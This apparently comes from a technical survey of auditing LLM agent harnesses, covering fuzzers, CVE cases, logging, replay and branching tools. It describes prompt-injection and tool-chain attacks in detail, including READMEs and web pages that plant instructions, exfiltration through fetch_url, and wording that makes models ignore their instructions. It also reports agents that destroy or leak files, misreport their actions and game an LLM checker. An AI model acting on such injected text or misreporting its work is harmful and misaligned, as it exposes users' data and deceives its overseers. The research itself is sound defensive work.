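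Containment can also hold while a skill does serious damage. A skill for comparing suppliers might legitimately declare both file reading and network access. If the model then reads a private file and requests a web address with the contents appended, it leaks the file using only capabilities declared in the manifest, so containment still holds.

### Termination and spending

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that an agent's work must end. In its design, a worker (usually a model with tools) attempts a step, and a separate check called a gate decides whether the result is acceptable. The worker cannot alter the gate, and the harness never accepts the worker's own report that a step is finished. A step limited to m attempts ends after at most m, provided that every call to the worker and the gate returns.

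Repairs complicate the proof, because a failed step can send work back to an earlier one and restore the attempts that later steps have used. If step v allows mᵥ attempts and the whole run allows R rounds of repair, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × the sum of all mᵥ

Three steps with limits of 3, 2 and 5 attempts can make at most 10 attempts in total without repairs, and at most 30 with two repair rounds. The proof of the formula uses two numbers, the repair rounds left and the attempts left. Each attempt lowers the number of attempts left. A repair may raise that number, but it always uses up a repair round, and the number of rounds left never increases.

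The theorem assumes that repairs share a single allowance for the whole run. If each step had its own allowance and a repair could restore it, two steps might send work back to each other forever. The theorem also assumes that a repair reruns only the chosen step and those that depend on it, although the formula holds without this condition. As before, every call must return. No step may be waiting for human approval, so the theorem doesn't cover an office assistant whose user has left an approval request unanswered.

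Limiting the number of attempts does not limit total model time, because a single attempt can use any amount of it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore enforce a declared ceiling during each attempt and reserve part of it for a written handover. A gate check that has started may finish, so a run can exceed its time ceiling by the length of that check. They report proving only termination and a theorem about completed work, and relying on tests for the rest of the engine.

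### Finding unbounded loops in existing projects

The termination proof applies to agents built on that engine. For existing agents, *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, which uses static analysis to detect infinite agentic loops. In these loops, model calls, tools or handoffs keep triggering one another without an effective limit.

IAL-Scan first collects loops, calls, stored data, exits and limits from the source code, and adds connections that the framework makes, such as tool dispatch and handoffs between agents. It then searches the resulting graph for groups of steps that can all lead back to one another. It keeps the groups that an agent can enter and that make costly calls or add to stored data, such as a message history.

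The detector then tests whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A ten-turn limit inside a helper agent does not stop another agent from starting that helper repeatedly. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit either. For example, whenever the model returns an empty reply, an NVIDIA sample assistant adds a retry request to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model keeps returning nothing, the calls continue and the conversation keeps growing.

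A scan of 6,549 Python projects produced 340 candidates. An LLM reduced these to 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code. The most common causes were retries without a cap (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). In all six false alarms, a limit existed but was hard to recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

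Checking the reports of two LLM-based alternatives revealed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, so its recall was at most 68 out of 75, or 91%. The LLM filter also gave different results on the same 340 candidates, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs. A project in which IAL-Scan reports no loops has therefore not been shown to terminate. A confirmed loop has no guaranteed stop, but with a real model it may still end after a few rounds.

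### Whether the proof describes the real program

The main objection to these proofs is that a correct theorem can still mislead, because it applies to a mathematical model of the code and the property proved may be the wrong one.

*Bounded Loops* contains a mismatch between model and code. It proves that if a graph of steps finishes as "done", the log contains a passing verdict for every step. The theorem's definition of "done" requires every step to pass, but the published scheduler also reports "done" when it has skipped some steps, and skipped steps have no verdict. The team found other mismatches itself, including six cases where no code enforced a declared limit.

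Tools create a similar gap. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's whole plan before any tool runs, assuming that each tool behaves as its contract states. If the contract for `fetch_url` says that it only reads, the system could approve a plan that uses it to leak a file. *Lean4Agent* (2026) goes further and assumes that a model step can produce the promised result if its requirements are met. Its proofs can therefore cover whether the steps of a workflow fit together, but they don't hold for every possible model output.

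Choosing the property to prove is at least as hard as proving it. On one benchmark reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, LLMs translated task descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A proof based on a mistranslation establishes the wrong property. People make such mistakes too. In a catalogue of agent loops that had already passed review, Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defective gates. Some gates accepted missing work, so a worker could pass by deleting the file it was supposed to correct.

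The reply to this objection is that an auditor can list a proof's assumptions and test them one by one.

| Assumption | A test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Every tool call passes through the dispatcher | Record network and file activity outside the harness, and look for any without a matching dispatcher entry |
| The extracted graph is complete | Log the transitions in real runs, and look for one that is missing from the graph |
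| Every call returns | Give the agent a tool that never answers |
| The repair count survives a restart | Stop the process during a repair and start it again |
| No loop runs more than k times | Ask the solver whether another round is possible |
| The gate rejects bad work | Delete or damage the work and run the gate |

Writing the assumptions down is useful in itself. When Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote out their scheduler, they noticed that only one of the three conditions behind the termination proof had a test. They then removed each condition to confirm that the tests would fail. Without the rule that reads the repair count from the log, the program never stopped.

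However, passing tests give limited reassurance. The team's repaired gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but when the team froze the gates and damaged the work in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3% of it. Some assumptions are also missing from the list. An early draft of *Bounded Loops* never defined what "done" meant for a whole graph, so the theorem about finished graphs had no precise meaning until an external audit of the proofs found the omission.

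## Running the agent to confirm suspected flaws

An auditor who suspects a flaw in a tool can call the tool directly with a bad argument, but this shows only how the tool handles the call. To show that the agent can make that call, the auditor needs to find a message or document that leads the model to pick that tool and supply that argument. Fuzzing automates this search. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, keeps those that come closest to a failure, and alters them for the next round.

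### How AgentFuzz searches for a message

Much of the work on fuzzing agents starts from AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. It aims at one sink at a time and uses information from inside the running program to guide the search. Suppose the office assistant has a calculator tool that accepts only text beginning with an equals sign, as in a spreadsheet, and passes the rest to `eval`. AgentFuzz would test it like this:

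1. It finds the call to `eval` in the source code and traces backwards through the callers, which gives the call chain `calculate` → `eval`.
2. An LLM infers from the function names what the tool does and writes a first message (a seed), such as a request to add up three invoices.
3. AgentFuzz sends the message to the agent and records which functions run.
4. It scores each message by how near the run came to `eval`, and picks the one with the highest score.
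5. It alters that message and runs the agent again, until a test value reaches `eval` or five minutes have passed.

AgentFuzz alters the message according to what went wrong. If the model chose a tool other than the calculator, an LLM rewords the request. If the model chose the calculator but the code rejected the argument for lacking an equals sign, AgentFuzz passes the failed condition to the solver Z3, which returns an argument that satisfies it. To put that argument into the message, AgentFuzz finds the longest piece of text that the message and the old argument share, here perhaps "120 + 85 + 40", and replaces it with the new argument.

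The score in step 4 is

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × closeness − 0.2 × m − 0.1 × c

Relevance is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the target call chain. Closeness is 1/x, where x is the smallest number of steps in the code between a function that ran and the sink. If the analysis finds no route, closeness is 0. The last two terms count how often AgentFuzz has already picked this message (m) and this call chain (c), so that it doesn't keep altering the same message.

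A request that leads the assistant to `read_file` might get a relevance of 1 and a closeness of 0, for a score of 0.5. A request that reaches the calculator and fails two steps before `eval` might get a relevance of 10 and a closeness of ½, for a score of 5.25. Closeness can add at most 0.5, the same as one point of relevance, so the LLM's relevance rating largely determines which message comes next. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with the full score but 27 without the relevance rating, about as many as the 26 it found when it picked messages at random.

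### What AgentFuzz found and missed

The 34 flaws came from 828 sinks in 20 open-source agents with web interfaces, and affected 14 of the agents. Manual review found no false alarms. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that reports call chains from static analysis, found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. By publication, 23 of the flaws had numbers in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list of known vulnerabilities.

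Most of these flaws were easy to reach, since the LLM's seeds triggered 25 of them without any alteration. When Liu and colleagues replaced those seeds with ready-made attack prompts, AgentFuzz found only 19 flaws, even though it could still alter the prompts.

AgentFuzz's recall is less certain. It found 97% of the flaws that it and LLMSmith had found between them, but that figure leaves out any flaws both tools missed. The team also read the code around 83 randomly chosen sinks from the 794 that AgentFuzz had not flagged, and found one real flaw. At that rate, the 794 sinks would contain about ten flaws, and recall would be about 78%. But one flaw in 83 is also compatible with a rate as high as 6.5%, which would mean about 52 missed flaws and a recall of only 40%.

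The missed flaw was in Devika, an agent that stores text from one message and passes it to a sink while handling a later one. AgentFuzz tests single messages, so it cannot find flaws of this kind.

During the search, AgentFuzz uses harmless test values, such as code that prints a digit. A model that passes these on may still refuse a real attack, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests by hand with harmful payloads and exploited all 34 flaws. In 14 cases they had to word the message so that the model ignored its instructions or its own caution, and in five they had to escape from a sandbox. The system prompt of Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, told the model to reject risky requests. Such a rule makes an attack less likely to succeed, but no code enforces it.

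In these tests, the attacker is the person typing messages to the agent. For the office assistant, that would be an employee attacking the company's own server. If AgentFuzz found no flaws, that would not rule out an attack from the supplier's web page, which reaches the model through `fetch_url`.

The same approach works for the runaway costs discussed in the previous section. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, which writes messages meant to make an agent use excessive resources. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

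### Flaws that need several tools

ChainFuzzer, by Wu and colleagues, traces chains of tools back from dangerous operations and then tests the chains it finds. In one example, a user asks an agent for a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger run code on the user's machine through a web page.

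The hard part is getting the model to follow a given chain of tool calls. ChainFuzzer has an LLM write a request that asks for the tools in order. It then runs the agent and compares the recorded calls with the intended chain. If they differ, an LLM identifies the cause, such as a missing file, a wrong argument or an approval step, and edits only the part of the request that failed. ChainFuzzer accepts a request as stable after five successful runs in a row.

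On 200 sampled chains, repairing the first request raised the share of runs in which the agents followed the intended chain from 27% to 95%.

ChainFuzzer then puts a test payload either in the user's message or in outside content that a tool reads. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer changes the payload's form and tries again with the same request. Each type of sink has its own check for whether the attack worked. For a database query, for example, the attack counts as successful only if the query returns an unexpected result, such as extra rows.

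ChainFuzzer was tested on 20 popular agents with a total of 998 tools. It obtained stable requests for 2,213 of 2,388 candidate chains and confirmed 365 flaws, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, and the test took 68 hours. ChainFuzzer found only 63 flaws without the chains, 96 without the repairs, and 132 without changes to refused payloads.

The count of 365 is generous for two reasons. First, in 140 cases the payload came from outside content, but the tester also wrote the user's request and named the steps in it. An attacker who controls only a web page has to wait for a user who asks for something similar, or get the model to take those steps without the user asking for them. The tests do not show how often either would happen.

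The check for command injection is also loose, because it counts a success whenever payload text influences the arguments of a function that runs system commands, even if that function belongs to a tool meant to run the user's commands. Of the 121 command-injection findings, 82 came from the user's own message, and whether these are flaws depends on whether the agent's operator meant to let users run commands. For this reason, Cui did not count some reproduced behaviours as vulnerabilities.

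### How AgentLens tests a path

AgentLens, the auditing tool whose path filter was described in an earlier section, plans each test from a graph that includes the agent's defences. Lv and colleagues build this graph in layers. Static analysis identifies the components, such as tools, memory and model interfaces, and the calls and data flows between them. AgentLens then labels components with suspected weaknesses, drawn from public vulnerability reports on similar software and a source-code scan by Claude Code, a coding agent. Finally, it records each guardrail with the component it protects and the rule it applies.

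For each path that survives the filter, an LLM receives the weaknesses and guardrails along it and writes a payload intended to get past those guardrails. It also writes a conversation of up to five turns that makes the payload part of an ordinary task. The payload can arrive through the chat, an uploaded document, a code repository or a tool result. AgentLens runs the conversation with the agent's defences switched on and checks for a predefined security violation. Experts then review the findings by hand.

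The main test covered five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Lines of code | Components marked as weak | Paths tested | Validated flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 813,631 | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The whole audit took about three hours and twenty minutes. The number of marked components poorly predicts the number of flaws. Roo-Code has ten times as much code as Aider and about half as many marked components, but more validated flaws. Goose has so many flaws because its tools widely accept outside values without checking them enough.

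The paths in the other 26 tests may still be unsafe, because a different payload or a longer conversation might have succeeded. Since the true number of flaws in these five agents is unknown, Lv and colleagues estimated recall on 20 known flaws in one version of OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 of them, or 75%. The team chose flaws with clear consequences that it could reproduce on Linux, so the 20 were not a random sample. Even if they had been, with so few flaws the result would be compatible with a true recall of about 51% to 91%.

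The LLM behind AgentLens, Claude Opus 4.6, might also have seen the public reports on OpenClaw during training. When the team ran that model on the same task by itself, it found none of the 20 flaws in one run and two in each of the other two. So memorization alone is unlikely to explain the 15 flaws AgentLens found, although the graph might help the model use what it memorized.

The team also removed parts of AgentLens one at a time. They published detailed results for Aider, where the full version found eight flaws. AgentLens found fewer when they removed the marked weaknesses, the information about guardrails, the paths or the multi-turn conversations. Without the guardrail information, for example, Aider's character filter and file restrictions blocked some of its payloads.

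A difference of one flaw in such a test can be due to chance. Over five repeated runs, the full version found seven flaws four times and eight once. With another model, GLM-5.2, it found seven. The repeated runs also reused the same graph, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the LLM scanned the source code again.

### Three tools on the same two agents

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz and Agent Audit, the static scanner from the section on reading source code. They pooled the findings of all three tools and checked them by hand.

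| Agent | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

AgentFuzz can find many call chains without producing a working test, as happened with Aider. The tool found 171 chains leading to 44 sinks. Lv and colleagues removed chains outside Aider's normal workflow, such as those in maintenance scripts, and chains that an attacker could not realistically exploit. AgentFuzz wrote 30 seed messages for the rest, and none reached a sink.

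The reason probably lies in how Aider works. AgentFuzz was designed for agents in which a message arrives through a web interface and leads the model to pick a tool with a descriptive name. Aider runs in a terminal, where ordinary code also recognises web addresses in a message and asks the user to confirm before fetching them. Other operations depend on files or edits from earlier turns. A single message will therefore often fail to reach the sink, however well it describes the target function.

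The totals also depend on what each tool is built to find. Aider has four published CVEs from the AgentLens audit, which concern skipped checks before a commit, a poisoned document, unsafe database code written by the model, and a request to an internal address. AgentFuzz monitors a fixed list of sinks, and only the request to an internal address clearly matches a type on it. AgentFuzz would have missed the other three even if every seed had worked. The gap between 8 and 0 therefore reflects a broader definition of a flaw as well as a better search.

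Agent Audit had no confirmed findings in Langflow. It flagged dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials, which matched its rule but were harmless. Its three confirmed findings in Aider show that a static scanner can still be useful without running anything. The published totals do not show whether AgentLens found the same three.

The team that built AgentLens also ran the comparison, configured the other tools and judged the findings, which is a reason for caution. One result agrees with outside work by Liu and colleagues, who had also reported three flaws in Langflow. The code and dataset for *Make Agent Defeat Agent* are public, so another team could repeat at least that part of the comparison.

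### Confirmed actions and poisoned documents

A successful test shows that something harmful happened, but not whether the harness was at fault. The 12 AgentLens findings with CVE numbers include clear harness failures and cases that are open to dispute. Their published descriptions suggest three groups:

| What the harm depends on | Cases |
|---|---|
| Code that breaks a boundary once it receives the request | MetaGPT reads files outside the workspace and imports planted code without a sandbox; Roo-Code applies patches outside the workspace and sends a login code unencrypted; Aider skips a repository's checks before a commit |
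| A model that follows an attacker's text | README files (Aider, Roo-Code); comments in code and replies from an MCP server (Roo-Code); coding standards that lead to unsafe database code (Aider, MetaGPT) |
| A user who confirms the action | Aider requests an internal address |

Roo-Code's patch flaw is easy to classify because the product's code fails to enforce its own rule that edits stay inside the workspace, whichever model wrote the patch. The unencrypted login code doesn't involve a payload.

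In a test of Aider, a README file gives a cloud provider's metadata address as the source of some documentation. Programs on a cloud machine can use this address to get details about the machine, sometimes including credentials. Aider asks the user to confirm the request and, once they do, sends it without checking whether the address is internal.

But the tester also played the user, and the user's message asked Aider to fetch the address as a test of the connection. So the test shows that nothing in the code restricts the destination, but not that a poisoned README could trigger the request without a cooperative user.

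The user's consent excuses the harness only if the user already has the access that the request uses. A developer who runs Aider on a personal machine could request the same address without Aider, so consenting grants no new access. If the office assistant did the same on a company server, an employee could use it to reach systems they aren't allowed to see. The employee's consent wouldn't excuse the harness in that case, because the harm would fall on the company.

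A later case lacks this ambiguity. In *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an MCP tool checked that an address was well formed but not where it led, and returned the fetched page to whoever had called the tool. INCIBE rates the flaw as high severity. On the same scale, its *CVE-2026-10177* (2026) gives the Aider case a low rating of 2.1 out of 10.

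CVE entries can also misplace a flaw. The entry for the Aider case points to the file `api_docs.py`. In the test that Lv and colleagues describe, Aider wrote a file of that name at the tester's request, but the missing check was in Aider's built-in web scraper. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists the vulnerability service VulDB as the body that assigned the number and describes the proposed fix as still awaiting acceptance (*CVE-2026-10177*, 2026). The CVE number therefore shows that VulDB accepted a report, not that Aider's developers agreed with it.

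In Aider's architect mode, one model plans a change and passes the plan to a second model, the editor, which makes the change. A tester hid malicious instructions in a README, the planning model followed them, and the editor put the tester's code into the project. VulDB's *Submit #819909* attributes this to a setting that skips the normal processing of user input when the plan reaches the editor.

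Restoring that processing would probably not have helped. VulDB describes the step as handling typed commands, file names and web addresses, none of which would reveal hostile code in an otherwise ordinary edit. Restoring it might also add a risk, because the planning model's text could then trigger commands meant for the user.

If the auditor holds the call fixed, as in the first section, the editor did its job by changing a source file as instructed. The harness broke none of its rules, so by this report's definitions the failure lies with the model. MITRE would still class the cause as a weakness in the product, because the harness mixed outside text into the prompt. The most useful finding for a developer is that the harness lacks a guardrail, such as a screen that shows each change before Aider writes it.

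The project had not responded to the report when INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10175* (2026) appeared, and NVD's *CVE-2026-10175* shows that the American National Vulnerability Database is not prioritizing the entry for further analysis of its own. Since outside opinion does not settle the matter, an audit report should state where the payload came from, what the user did in the test and exactly which rule the code broke, or propose a rule if there was none.

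### What repeated runs prove

A single failed attack is weak evidence that a flaw can't be exploited, because the model may behave differently on the next run. Repeating the test lets the auditor estimate an upper bound on how often the attack succeeds.

Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass without a success is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, 300 clean runs would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean runs, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Other numbers of runs give these limits:

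| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to ChainFuzzer's stability test. Five successes in a row are compatible with a request that fails almost half the time, and a request that works in 80% of runs would pass the test about one time in three. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured success over ten runs.

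A limit of 1% may not be low enough. An assistant that handles 10,000 such requests a day could fail on 100 of them. The limit also applies to the average failure rate across whatever the auditor tested. If the 300 runs cover 30 paths equally, each path gets ten, and ten clean runs only limit that path's failure rate to about 26%.

Runs can also fail to be independent without anyone noticing. If the auditor sends one message 300 times with the model's randomness turned down, the runs will be nearly identical, and the auditor will learn almost nothing about how the agent handles other messages. If the assistant's memory carries over between runs, an early refusal may make later ones more likely. Before each run, the auditor should reset the environment and draw a message from a stated set.

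The result holds only for the model version, harness version, configuration and distribution of inputs that the auditor tested. An attacker can choose inputs outside that distribution. For 100 confirmed flaws, Wu and colleagues compared five repetitions of the original payload with five altered versions, keeping the rest of the request the same. The original payload worked in 18% of runs and the altered ones in 89%. The sample favours the altered payloads, because it contains only flaws that ChainFuzzer had already triggered. Even so, an auditor who had tested only the original wording would have underestimated the attack's success rate by a factor of almost five, and repeating that test more often would not have corrected the estimate.

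## Evidence from recorded and replayed environment state

After a test attack succeeds, the auditor has to find the step that went wrong and show that a repair would have stopped the attack. Both tasks need a record of the environment around each tool call. The same record can also reveal harm in everyday use.

### What to record around a tool call

Many existing logs lack the fields that an auditor needs most. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which researchers replayed stored agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The runs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the rules could do little more than flag risky types of action. They flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

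A more useful record of a tool call contains the following:

| What to record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The model's raw text and the call that the parser made from it | Whether the parser changed the call |
| The rule that allowed the call, or the user's answer and the exact text on the screen | Whether the permission covered this action |
| The state before and after the call | What the call changed |
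| The tool's full result and the part that the harness passed to the model | Whether the harness hid an error or cut off text |
| A sequence number and a time | Whether the steps came in the right order |
| Versions of the model, harness, tools, tool descriptions and settings | Whether someone else can repeat the run |

Harness code should write these records and keep them where the agent cannot edit them. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

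The full state is usually too large to copy at every call. Instead, the harness can store a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. A hash shows that a file has changed but not how, so the harness should also keep the old version of anything an auditor may need to inspect.

### Comparing files and a database

Suppose the office assistant works on one folder and a database, `office.db`. The database has a table of sent emails, `outbox`, and a table of approvals. The user asks the assistant to find the delivery date and email it to Dana. The auditor compares the state before and after each call.

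| Call | Change in the folder | Change in the database |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` on `customers.csv` | none | none |
| `fetch_url` on a supplier's address | none | none |
| `send_email` to Dana | none | one new row in `outbox` and one in `approvals` |

The final state is what the user wanted: one email, the right recipient and one approval. But it would look the same if a bug made the harness send the email first and open the approval window afterwards, as long as the user then clicked the button. To catch this, the auditor needs the order of the steps. If `step` is the sequence number and `message_hash` is a hash of the recipients, subject and body, this query returns every email without an earlier approval of the same message:

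```sql
SELECT o.id
FROM outbox o
LEFT JOIN approvals a
  ON a.message_hash = o.message_hash
 AND a.step < o.step
WHERE a.id IS NULL;
```

The query still misses duplicate emails. If the mail server is slow and the harness sends the message again, both emails match the same approval, so the query returns nothing. Shah and Kathrotia report that agents can reuse a single approval in this way when they retry, delegate or resume after a crash. The auditor also has to count how many emails used each approval.

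Comparing the state at the start and end of a session can also miss a forbidden step. If an agent copies the customer list into a shared folder and deletes the copy two calls later, the comparison shows no change. Comparing the state after every call reveals both steps. If the company adds a tool for running scripts, one script could make and delete the copy within a single call, and only a log of individual file operations would show either step.

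The first two calls in the table changed nothing on the company's machine, but one of them read the customer list, which the task didn't require. The calls could have leaked data as described in the first section, by adding a line from the list to the web address. To find out, the auditor needs a log of what `read_file` returned and what `fetch_url` sent. Logging outgoing requests at the edge of the company's network also catches any that bypass the harness.

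### What agents do to users' files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, an agent had done harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Of these cases, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached outside the project folder, so an auditor who compares only that folder would miss it.

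Agents' own accounts were poor evidence of what they had done. Where the reports described an agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Where the reports said when users noticed the harm, 83% of cases were noticed immediately, although public reports over-represent visible harm. Security researchers reported the cases in which the victim stayed unaware, and these typically involved stolen credentials.

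The harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports and the model to 168; some reports had more than one cause. In 77 reports, the harness applied its rules to built-in tools but not to shell commands, so an agent that is barred from opening a file with `read_file` can still print it with `cat`. Another 52 reports involved filters that allowed or blocked commands based on their text, which is a poor predictor of their effects. For example, `make` may build a program or delete its source code, depending on a script that the filter does not read.

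The same team built YoloFS, a filesystem layer for Linux that records effects instead of commands. All file operations by the agent's commands go through it. YoloFS holds back every change until the user accepts it, and keeps a journal of created, changed, deleted and renamed files. Each entry identifies the previous version, so the journal shows what an individual command changed. By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, and the agent can return to an earlier one. If it does, the journal keeps the abandoned steps, which an auditor may need in order to work out what went wrong. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, is less suitable because it misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore. An agent can also delete Git's history.

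YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads a file that no rule covers, because reading a secret can't be undone. The journal records each access that triggered a prompt or that YoloFS refused. It doesn't record reads that an existing rule allowed, so an auditor looking for leaks would need a separate log of reads.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, although the user could still reject them. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The list showed the deletion, but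 judging it still required knowing whether it was allowed.

The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so each list of changes was short. A large project could produce hundreds of changes per command, and a harmful change would be easier to overlook.

### Judging compliance from the database

Code can check some rules by reading the tool calls and the database. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated flight-booking agent that has eight tools and must follow 20 policies. A small language model plays the customer and tries to make the agent break the policies, with access only to the conversation. Each policy has a separate checker with access to the conversation, tool calls, tool outputs and database. *PROBE* uses the checkers' results to train the customer model.

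In one test, the customer requested a flight to an airport without naming a departure city. The agent correctly replied by asking for the city. But it had also called the search tool without the required departure field, a policy violation that nobody could have found from the reply.

Code checked 16 of the policies, and an LLM helped judge the other four during training. Two annotators later examined 208 cases from these four. They agreed almost perfectly, but the LLM matched their shared verdict in only 39.6% of cases. One of the four policies requires a clear confirmation before any change to a booking, and every violation of it that the LLM reported was false. One training method exploited this weakness: reported violations of that policy rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a check in code confirmed none of them.

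When Mishra and colleagues scored all 20 policies with code, the best trained models exposed violations of 11. A larger model without this training exposed violations of seven, and a fixed set of scripted conversations exposed violations of one. The agent may still violate the other nine policies. Many of them apply only when it books, holds, cancels or changes a flight, but over 90% of its tool calls were searches. One customer repeatedly asked to book for eight people, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the checker for the passenger limit had no booking to check. An auditor should therefore report how often the agent could have violated each policy, as well as how often it did.

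### Replaying a run with one changed response

A record of a run can also be the starting point for an experiment. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present a tool that repeats a run while changing one tool response. It works in three stages:

1. AgentCheck runs the agent with its real tools and saves each response, along with the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call.
2. It runs the agent again on the same task. When a call matches a saved one, AgentCheck returns the saved response without running the tool, but it alters one response chosen by the tester.
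3. If the agent fails, the tester adds a possible fix and repeats the run with the same altered response. AgentCheck confirms the fix only if the agent passes every check that it failed before.

For the office assistant, the altered response could be the supplier's page with an added instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. If the assistant tries to send the list only when the page contains the instruction, the instruction is the likely cause. A model's behaviour varies by chance, so the tester should run both versions several times. The bound from the previous section limits what can be concluded from a few clean runs.

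AgentCheck has twelve types of fault, four in each of three families. Tool faults include timeouts and error codes. Data faults are stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty responses. Security faults include hidden instructions and attempts to make the agent send data out.

In tests of five agents on 120 scenarios, the best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. Data faults were the hardest to handle. The best agent passed 29 of the 40 scenarios with data faults and 76 of the other 80, while the weakest passed 13 and 64. One scenario asked for India's current population, but the altered tool response gave the 2011 census figure. Three agents presented it as current, although the response included the year. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised success on some tool faults from as low as 30% to 100%, but no fix helped much with stale data, and retrying can't help if the tool returns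 the same old figure each time.

These scores come from a bundled set of scenarios with fixed responses, so that every agent faced the same conditions. They don't measure how well AgentCheck works when it has to go back to real tools partway through a run.

### Why a replay becomes less faithful

AgentCheck has to run real tools once the agent makes a call that has no saved response. Suppose that in the first run the office assistant read a file, fetched the supplier's page and emailed Dana. In the second run, the altered page leads the model to read `customers.csv`. AgentCheck uses real tools for that call and for later calls.

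The saved responses record what the tools returned, but they don't restore the environment to its state at that moment. If someone has edited `customers.csv` since the first run, the assistant reads the new version, and the result may differ for a reason unrelated to the altered page.

Replay can also leave the environment in the wrong state when recorded calls changed it. Suppose the first run had created a report before fetching the page. During the replay, AgentCheck returns the saved success message without creating the report again. If the auditor has reset the environment, the report is missing when a later live call tries to open it. If not, the environment still contains every change the first run made, including the email to Dana. The live call should act on the state at the point of divergence, written s in the first section, but neither option supplies that state.

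A replay can also diverge without any fault. The model may word the email to Dana slightly differently, and because the arguments no longer match, AgentCheck sends a real email. An auditor should use test accounts for such runs and mark in the report where live calls began, because evidence from before that point is stronger.

### Branching from a running session

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by copying the environment itself at the point of interest. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that does this while the programs are still running. It puts them in a container, an isolated set of processes with its own files, and creates branches from it. Each branch inherits the processes, memory, files and internal network connections, then runs separately. The branches share memory until one changes something, and the system then copies only the affected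 part. Running the system does not require administrator rights.

An auditor could pause the office assistant just before it sends an email and create three branches, in which the user approves, declines, or doesn't answer. If the harness sends the email after the user declines or doesn't answer, the approval check has failed. Because the branches share the same history, no earlier difference can explain the result.

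Branching is fast enough to use often. Creating a branch of a session in Innovus, a chip-design program, took 1.03 seconds, while saving the session and loading it into a new copy of the program took 86.5 seconds. After the branches had done some work, six of them used 12.2 GB of memory instead of 27.9 GB. Guo and colleagues ran fixed sequences of tool operations without an LLM, so these figures show how much time and memory branching takes, but not how well it works in an audit.

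The branches do not include anything outside the container. If the agent emails Dana in two branches, she gets two emails, and deleting one branch does not recall its email. Two branches may also share a login on a remote website, so logging out in one can break the other. Returning a branch to an earlier state does not undo a payment, a published post or the sending of a secret to an attacker.

For tests, the auditor can put a substitute mail server inside the container, so each branch gets its own copy. The results depend on how closely the substitute resembles the real server, as with the substitutes used in symbolic execution. In live use, a harness can hold outgoing actions in a queue until a check passes. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system in which this reduced irreversible mistakes.

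### Failures when the harness moves state

Environment state can also be wrong even when every tool works, because the harness moves information between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. Shah and Kathrotia identify eight such transfers and propose a record and a check for each. Three of these transfers can lose or corrupt information that the harness already has.

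Compaction shortens a long context, usually by replacing older messages with a summary. Suppose the user tells the office assistant at the start never to email anyone outside the company. If the summary leaves this out, the model no longer has the rule. In an earlier experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the tested methods kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. In practice, lost instructions contributed to 28 of the 290 reports on file misuse.

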